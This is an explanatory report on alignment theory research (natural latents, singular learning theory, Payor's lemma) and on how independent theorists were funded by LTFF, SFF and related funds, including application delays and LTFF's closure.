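Wentworth and Lorell start from an old problem in philosophy. Two people can make the same predictions about the world while explaining it with entirely different concepts. If an AI system's concepts were that different from ours, we might have no way to point to something we care about in its model of the world. In practice, though, people learn new words from a few examples, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when concepts are guaranteed to match.

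A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, the observed parts are independent of each other, so one part gives no further information about another.
- **Redundancy:** each part on its own is enough to work out the latent. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, uses a weaker version, in which it must be possible to recover the latent after removing any one part.

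When a coin with an unknown bias is flipped 2,000 times, the bias is at least approximately a natural latent over the first and second thousand flips. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch by looking at the first, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points.

Two single flips wouldn't be enough. They would still be independent given the bias, but nobody can work out a coin's bias from one flip. The total number of heads is also a poor substitute for the bias. If a coin landed heads six times in ten, and nine of the flips include five heads, the remaining flip must have been heads. Knowing the total therefore makes the flips depend on each other, so mediation fails. The slight uncertainty in an estimate of the bias prevents this.

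### The translation theorem

The main result follows from a simpler one. If two parts are independent once a variable M is known, and another variable, R, can be worked out from either part alone, then R can be worked out from M. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Given M, the two parts are independent, so the value of R calculated from the first is independent of the value calculated from the second. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. R is therefore fixed once M is known.

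Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent that makes those parts independent. Alice wants a guarantee that she can calculate her latent from Bob's, whatever his is. If hers is a natural latent, that guarantee follows directly from the simpler result.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that redundancy is necessary, meaning that Alice's latent must be calculable from either part alone. Bob could use the entire first part as his latent, because once he knows it, he can learn nothing more from it about the second. Alice's latent must therefore be calculable from the first part alone. The same argument applies to the second part.

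Temperature is their standard physical example. Separate regions of a gas at equilibrium all have the same temperature, and their detailed states are otherwise nearly independent. An AI system might describe the gas in a way no physicist would recognise, but if its description accounts for everything the regions have in common, the temperature can be calculated from it.

The theorem still works, with a small error, when its two conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for the question of whether heads or tails came up more often in the coin's first thousand flips. The second thousand flips almost always give the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit). The theorem then guarantees that the true bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from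 coins that are very close to fair.

### Errors and open questions

A small group of people has read this work closely. One of them published *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, which gives a second proof of the simpler result, using algebra instead of diagrams. Others found a serious mistake in a related result.

In the summer of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem about "resampling", which replaces a latent with a fresh random draw based on only one of the observed parts. They claimed that the new latent would meet the redundancy condition almost as well as the old one. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that this was false while working through the proof for a project at the theory group Dovetail. The proof dropped a term on the assumption that it would shrink to zero, but it doesn't for very rare outcomes.

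Lorell announced a repair about two weeks later, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). He replaced the measure of error with one that treats the two distributions symmetrically, which let him prove that resampling approximately preserves both conditions. If each original error is 0.01, no new error can exceed 0.09. He wasn't sure whether he and Wentworth should adopt the new measure everywhere, since their earlier work used the old one. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the faulty result.

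The episode reflects well on the people involved, who read each other's work closely. It also shows the risk of funding theory that appears mostly as forum posts, because an error lasts until somebody with the right skills happens to look for it. In this case the readers came from another small theory group that depends on some of the same funders.

The translation theorem itself has a problem that is harder to repair. It requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions, which a person and an AI system never will. A counterexample shows that even a tiny difference in their predictions can go with a large difference in the information their natural latents carry. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, the theorems aren't always robust to such differences, but a version based on Solomonoff induction is, and there are probably other ways around the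 problem. However, no real system can carry out Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program.

Even with exact agreement, the theorem only guarantees that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that somebody still has to find the natural latents in a particular system and match them to words. Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Temperature has one of the cleanest definitions in science, and it is far from obvious that "harm" or "consent" would meet the same conditions. If they don't, the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for the concepts that matter most for alignment.

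### Singular learning theory at Timaeus

Timaeus, which SFF supported in 2024 and 2025, works much more directly with neural networks. Its theory comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who studied statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, a class that includes neural networks.

The central formula concerns how strongly a Bayesian learner favours one region of possible parameter settings over another. After *n* examples, it favours the region with the lowest "free energy", which is approximately

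*nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *L* is the average error of the best setting in the region, and *λ*, the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the parameters must be set to stay close to that error. *λ* is half the number of parameters in ordinary statistical models but can be much smaller in neural networks.

Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, between −1 and 1. If the error is *w*², *w* must be within 0.01 of zero to keep the error below 0.0001. If the error is *w*⁴, *w* only needs to be within 0.1 of zero, so the range of acceptable settings is ten times as wide. The learning coefficient is ½ for *w*² and ¼ for *w*⁴, so the solution with the wider range has the lower coefficient.

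The formula predicts that a learner may switch suddenly from one solution to another as data accumulates. Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.02 and a coefficient of 10, while a better one has an error of 0.01 and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 examples, the crude solution has the lower free energy, about 292 against 561, so the learner adopts it. With 100,000 examples, the better solution has the lower free energy, about 1,576 against 2,115. The switch comes at about 43,000 examples. If real networks develop in similar stages, researchers could look for the moment when a new ability, or a new kind of bad behaviour, appears.

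Nobody can calculate *λ* exactly for a large network. Researchers estimate it by randomly varying the parameters around the trained solution, while constantly pulling them back towards low error, and measuring the average rise in error. In the example, the error rises twice as much for *w*² as for *w*⁴, matching the ratio of their *λ* values. Timaeus can repeat this estimate at different points in training and compare changes in *λ* with changes in what the network can do.

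The main theoretical weakness is that Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner given more and more data. Companies train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps and can get stuck where a Bayesian learner would not, so researchers have to establish the link between the two by experiment. Random wandering also explores only a tiny part of a large network's possible settings, and the estimate can depend on how the researcher tunes the wandering. *λ* can still be a useful measurement where the Bayesian account is only roughly true.

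### Agent foundations outside MIRI

After MIRI largely gave up theory, the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped keep agent foundations research going elsewhere. Its 2025 round supported Sam Eisenstat's programme, James Payor's work and the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE).

Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses a similar subject to natural latents. It concerns how to divide information into pieces so that answering any one question requires only a few of them. For instance, the weather affects both a picnic and a harvest, so it is better stored once, as its own piece, than repeated in the notes on each. The hope is that people who organise the same information efficiently will end up with corresponding pieces, which would explain why different minds share concepts.

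Payor's lemma is short enough to prove here. It concerns programs that can read each other's code and prove things about it. Let *x* be any statement, and let C be the conditional "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". The lemma applies when one can prove that *x* follows from C being provable. In that case, *x* itself is provable:

1. If *x* is true, then C is true as well, because its conclusion holds.
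2. So if *x* is provable, C is provable.
3. By assumption, *x* follows if C is provable. Therefore, if *x* is provable, *x* is true. This is C, which is now proved.
4. Since C is provable, the assumption gives *x*.

To apply the lemma, let *x* be the statement C, "everyone in the group cooperates", and design each program to cooperate exactly when it can prove C. The lemma's assumption then holds by design, so all the programs cooperate. This works for any number of programs, even if their code differs. A member that always refuses to cooperate can't exploit the others, because they can't prove C if their proof system is consistent, and so they refuse too.

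Logicians could already use Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, to get cooperation between programs. Payor's argument avoids the specially built self-referential sentence that the usual proof of Löb's theorem needs. This makes Payor's lemma simpler to understand and perhaps easier to adapt, for example to real programs, which have limited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem with such limits in 2019.

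Today's AI models aren't programs of this kind. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can prove from those numbers whether a model will cooperate. A defender could still argue that the lemma shows what cooperation between transparent agents requires, and that AI systems may one day write and inspect simpler programs that act for them. The lemma's usefulness would then depend on technology that somebody else has to build.

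### How the four programmes compare

Kosoy's programme has the strongest academic record of the four in the sources discussed here, with a refereed paper at a specialist conference and theorems that learning theorists outside alignment can assess. Review of natural latents has been active but informal. Readers found an error within about two months, sooner than many journals send a first decision, but no one was obliged to check the work.

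Singular learning theory is the easiest to test on real models, because its central quantity can be estimated for a trained network. The infra-Bayesian experiments used two-option games, and the worked calculation in *Natural Latents* used a coin. Neither shows whether its theory would help with a language model. The published work on these two programmes doesn't describe any use by an AI company, though Kosoy and Pathak used commercial models to improve their proofs.

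The programmes have also given newcomers something to work on, although it is hard to say how many will stay. SPAR's fourteen participants produced a working agent. LTFF made small grants to people who wanted to learn or explain these theories. Gillen and Harwood learned enough about natural latents to correct the work of the people who invented the concept.

Some of the remaining gaps are open questions rather than failures. For example, nobody has yet found a fast algorithm that achieves √*T* regret in Appel and Kosoy's multi-step tasks, or shown that none can exist, and another grant might help to settle this. The proof of Payor's lemma is complete, and more work on it wouldn't make the lemma apply to neural networks. The NP-hardness results are also complete, and are useful now because other theorists can use them to avoid searching for algorithms that almost certainly don't exist.

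The translation theorem holds for agents who agree exactly, but the most natural extension to agents who nearly agree is false. A funder considering another year of this work could reasonably ask for a version that covers near agreement and for a natural latent found in a trained network. Either would be much better evidence of usefulness than another theorem about coins.

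## What grantees, applicants and fund managers report

John Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later. He wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) that he would earn about $90,000 that year, chose his own research agenda and spent about a day on each grant application. He recommended the career warmly, but he was one of its successes. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had funded him several times, he knew some of its managers, and the fund was then complaining that it had too few good projects to fund.

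### Working alone

Wentworth thought independent work suited alignment theory because nobody yet knew the right way to describe the problem. A researcher with no employer can start from a new description without fitting it into somebody else's agenda. He compared the field to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, each writer felt forced to rebuild the subject from its foundations. The drawback is that theorists must spend a lot of time explaining what they are doing, and why, to each other and to funders.

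Wentworth also passed on Oliver Habryka's view that, to get funded, LTFF applicants usually needed either a proposal or public writing that showed they understood the alignment problem, or a reference from someone the managers trusted. Good proposals were rare and newcomers seldom had referees, so Wentworth advised newcomers to write on LessWrong. He guessed that LTFF funded most people who could clearly say what the field's most important problems were and how they would solve them.

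Wentworth's own year without a grant shows the main financial risk. He thought somebody with his background who knew what they wanted from the start would need only a few months, but that still requires savings. Another independent researcher, commenting on his guide, described avoiding any gap in employment by starting alignment research as a side project, but warned that some jobs leave no time or energy for this.

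Isolation is harder to plan for. Wentworth wrote that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes so much work. A newcomer can therefore publish for months without learning whether people disagree, don't understand or haven't read the posts. He suggested writing to researchers to ask for comments, which he said works much better than waiting. He also expected making connections in the field to take a long time, especially for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

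A later reviewer of the guide had sent it to several people and thought its advice was about right, but wanted to hear from someone who had started a research career by following it.

### Refine's attempt to produce new theorists

LTFF paid Adam Shimi to work on goal-directedness. He later ran Refine, a programme at his employer, Conjecture, that aimed to help other people become independent theorists, with money from LTFF. Its founding post, *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, argued that the field needed far more approaches and that the available mentors mostly steered newcomers towards a few existing ones.

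In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) judged the programme by how many of its five participants had developed radically different research agendas, and scored it zero out of five. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before starting research.

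The participants were much happier with the programme. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. This is weak evidence, since only five people took part and they were giving feedback to their own organiser. They had also published about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply, although others were critical.

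Shimi blamed the result partly on having advertised mostly on effective altruist and rationalist websites. The applicants therefore had similar backgrounds, and he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought an independent theorist needed to be eager to start, able to cope with the emotional and material difficulties, full of ideas and willing to change their mind. Every participant fell short on at least one of these. He regretted not giving them a broad overview of existing research at the start.

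He decided against running a second group because he wanted to focus on his own research at Conjecture and thought MATS was doing a good job of producing conceptual researchers. Someone who discussed the results with him later thought his standard was too harsh, since even an excellent programme would rarely produce a genuinely new direction. That criticism seems fair, and a group of five was too small to show whether Refine could have produced one.

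### Mentors and independence

One reason to fund organisations with mentors is that working alone can be difficult. An LTFF manager wrote in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* (2024) that "the experience of being a grantee can often be quite poor", and thought that mentors and a structured organisation probably added a lot of value for trainees. A theorist working alone may spend months on an idea that a colleague could have shown to be wrong in an afternoon. An employer can also handle payroll taxes, arrange health insurance and, in some countries, sponsor a work visa, all of which grantees have to sort out themselves.

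Mentors would help the funder too. LTFF's managers often couldn't follow the mathematics in the projects they funded, and a mentor who works with a theorist every week can tell whether the project is making progress.

The best reply is that mentors pass on their own agendas. A commenter on *What I Learned Running Refine* pointed out that MATS assigns each participant to one mentor and puts less emphasis on radically new ideas. If the current approaches are mostly wrong, training more people in them won't help much. Wentworth makes the same point using early optics, though his argument would justify almost any unconventional project, including bad ones.

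Independence from AI companies is another reason to fund individuals. The companies pay for a large part of technical safety research, and the manager argued in the 2024 post that people who hope to work for them may be reluctant to criticise them. Researchers on outside grants can speak more freely. The manager was fundraising at the time, and conceded that LTFF's grants came nowhere near balancing the companies' influence. The argument supports funding independent institutes just as much as individuals.

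For newcomers, the case for mentors is stronger. Wentworth's guide was for people who already had the technical skills and wanted to set their own direction, and few recent graduates fit that description. By 2024, LTFF was making fewer grants to people at the start of their careers and more to people who already had some training. More than two thirds of the participants in a typical MATS group applied to the fund afterwards, so a stipend often came after mentoring.

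The most productive theorists also worked with others. Wentworth proved his main results with David Lorell, and Vanessa Kosoy published hers with co-authors. They kept control of their agendas and had someone to check their work. The Agent Foundations Field Network has tried to offer newcomers similar support without a permanent employer. Its organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, describes an intensive retreat where participants taught each other, argued at whiteboards and could ask mentors about research methods.

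### The collapse of FTX

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, stopped paying grants. Researchers counting on its money had to find another funder quickly. Those who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate try to recover some payments made in the previous two years. A charity might have reserves to cover such a claim, but an individual could easily have spent the whole stipend on rent.

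Many of the people affected applied to LTFF. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal writes that the collapse brought more applications and made each decision harder, because there was less money elsewhere for anyone the fund rejected. At least one manager was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath, and another left because of the demands of serving on the board of Effective Ventures, LTFF's parent organisation. Bergal apologised to applicants and said the fund had been significantly less reliable in the eight months since the collapse.

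LTFF responded by raising its funding threshold and appealing to donors. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023) asked the public for about $2.7 million for LTFF over six months, when the fund expected only $720,000 without the appeal. The shortage arose partly because many MATS participants were applying at once for money to continue the research they had begun. They were good applicants and couldn't wait long, but LTFF had less to give them than it would have a year earlier.

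EA Funds also began to separate from Open Philanthropy. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) said the change should make small projects less dependent on a single funder and people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was to step down as LTFF's chair. The separation came when LTFF badly needed money and experienced managers.

### Waiting for an answer

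LTFF's website had told applicants to expect a decision within eight weeks, and typically within four. During a public question session that Zhang announced in September 2023, Ryan Carey called the fund's delays a severe malfunction. Zhang had just estimated the average wait at about two months, and Carey pointed out that this included the easy decisions. He also understood that some applicants had to send several emails after the deadline to find out what was happening.

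The managers responded differently. Zhang apologised and called the criticism "very fair". Caleb Parikh disagreed, saying he had heard similar complaints about all the other established funders in the field. Habryka said the fund would have been doing well if the number of grants hadn't grown about fivefold in one to two years. A commenter with long experience of charity fundraising guessed that two months was faster than 80 per cent of institutional funders. But an independent researcher may have no salary during the wait, unlike most university scientists who wait six months for a grant.

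Suppose a theorist has a six-month stipend and allows four months for the next funding decision. To avoid a gap in income, they must apply after two months, when they are unlikely to have much to show. If they apply after four months, they may have a better proposal but risk two months without income. The wait therefore makes short grants a poorer test of theoretical work, as well as causing stress.

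A lack of money lengthened the waits, because LTFF was keeping borderline applications on hold and, as Zhang explained, trying to interest other funders in them. It didn't always tell the applicants this. AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, ran out of money while waiting for LTFF. Its organiser learned only later that the fund was short of money and would already have rejected the project if it had been below the normal bar.

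By then LTFF's silence had also made an individual donor hesitate. The donor could have funded the group for a year but assumed that LTFF knew of some problem with it. The organiser, who was burnt out and giving up the project, asked mainly for better communication, since one sentence about the fund's finances might have persuaded the donor. LTFF hadn't rejected the project, though donors do have good reason to be wary of projects that other funders have passed over.

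The angriest complaint concerned LTFF's sister fund for community projects. In *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2024), an applicant named Igor, who provided mental health support, accused its managers of repeatedly missing the dates by which they had promised decisions. He had stopped taking new clients because he expected a grant. Parikh replied that the dates were aims, not promises, and that the fund had to show its lawyers a clear public benefit before it could pay for mental health support. The fund had rejected the original proposal, but Parikh had kept Igor waiting while he looked for a version the lawyers would accept. Parikh regretted this and thought a plain rejection would have been kinder.

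Others in the discussion described similar treatment. An LTFF applicant had waited four months and received no answer to emails. Someone funded after a long delay was more forgiving and attributed the delay to "overworked people dealing with a tough legal situation".

Parikh answered with figures for all of EA Funds' programmes. For applications from the previous 90 days, the mean decision time was 25 days and the median 20. On an anonymous feedback form, applicants had rated the process 4.67 out of 5 overall, 4.58 for processing time and 4.7 for communication with evaluators. He didn't say how many applicants, or what share of them, had filled in the form, so the scores may come mainly from those who were pleased.

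A critic in the same discussion explained that the decision times were also likely to look too short. Suppose ten people applied 90 days ago. Eight got an answer after 15 days, and the other two will wait 180 days in total. The average wait so far is 30 days, but the final average will be 48. The critic asked EA Funds to publish figures for applications at least three months old, including the share still waiting. Parikh thought that a few very long delays made the general experience much worse.

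Some applicants would have preferred fixed rounds. In a comment on *Uncommon career advice*, one wrote that they had probably applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) more often than to LTFF, mostly because SFF had deadlines. They added that fixed rounds also make it clearer when a rejected applicant may try again. LTFF's rolling system let people apply when they needed money but gave managers no quiet period to clear a backlog.

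Unexplained rejections caused less anger than long waits, but they left applicants not knowing what to improve. *hamp's Shortform* describes a generic rejection from EA Funds for a small community-building grant. In the same email, EA Funds asked for feedback on how it had done.

### Paperwork at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF's applicants complain more about its forms. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) describes a for-profit project whose organiser had to set up a company and open a business bank account before applying. An online bank rejected the company, probably because it was only days old and a co-founder had a poor credit score. The organiser then went to a local bank, where an employee could look at the documents. This rule is hardest on the newest projects, because people usually form a company after they have some money.

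Austin Chen, who helped several projects apply through his platform Manifund, called SFF's application the most complicated he had ever seen. In the same conversation, Habryka said applicants had to fill in overlapping forms and could lose their chance of a grant by forgetting one answer. Both men run programmes that compete with SFF, and Habryka was about to launch Lightcone Commons. Chen also praised SFF for letting recipients spend its grants as they see fit and for paying speculation grants fairly quickly.

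Habryka complained mainly that SFF had suddenly blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations. By his account, about 25 groups had been told they would get money and then had to wait. He guessed that the delayed grants came to between $3 million and $10 million, and said the block finally made him build a competitor. It wasn't aimed at theorists, but it shows that applicants can't count on even a quick commitment from an evaluator until the money arrives.

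### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

In late 2024, the manager who had admitted that grantees often had a poor experience still argued for keeping LTFF open. In January 2022, people had talked seriously about replacing it, but most of the proposed replacements had never appeared or had covered only part of its work. The manager put the minimum useful budget at well over $1 million a year, since $1 million paid for only about ten researchers at $100,000 each. The managers decided to close the fund less than two years later.

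In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) gave his own reasons for the closure and said his colleagues might not share all of them. The LTFF had few competitors in 2017, but by 2026 other funders were making many grants for technical safety, career changes and policy. He also thought he and the other managers had more valuable things to do. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, which Parikh hoped would get many ambitious projects started.

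He thought the field needed people who could spot important ideas that others had missed, and, like Habryka, he considered full-time grant-making a poor way to develop that ability. He doubted that the field's main problem was a shortage of people to read applications, but he accepted that small grants benefit from dedicated staff.

LTFF's place within the Centre for Effective Altruism also caused difficulty, because many of the grants Parikh liked best created legal or reputational risks for the Centre. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed that he had begun to limit what he would consider. He thought the Centre was right to be careful but no longer wanted to work under those limits.

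Parikh didn't want to give the fund's name to a new team because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The new fund would have to build its own reputation.

LTFF's managers had about $3.7 million left. They set aside about $2.8 million to distribute themselves and about $0.9 million for the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin, who heads that fund, may recommend how to distribute the $2.8 million, but LTFF's managers make the final decision. They also sent almost all the LTFF applications they had permission to share to Lightcone Commons, so those applicants didn't need to start again.

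This leaves the old donors' money under the people they had trusted, but it also sends much of it through a platform that one of those people runs. Lightcone agreed to waive its usual 5 per cent fee, about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the larger conflict of interest was that many grant recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was unavoidable in such a small field and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it.

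The Transformative AI Fund offers individuals much of what LTFF did. EA Funds says the fund is always open to applications. Parikh wanted to preserve a well-known place where people could apply without an introduction. He says the new fund still covers the kinds of grants that caused legal trouble at LTFF, and that EA Funds is trying to make them easier to process.

EA Funds hasn't yet promised a response time and has warned that decisions will be slower in the first few months. It says it will publish figures in its quarterly reports. Given the complaints about LTFF, the most useful figures would be the slowest decision times as well as the average, and how many grants went to people working on their own.
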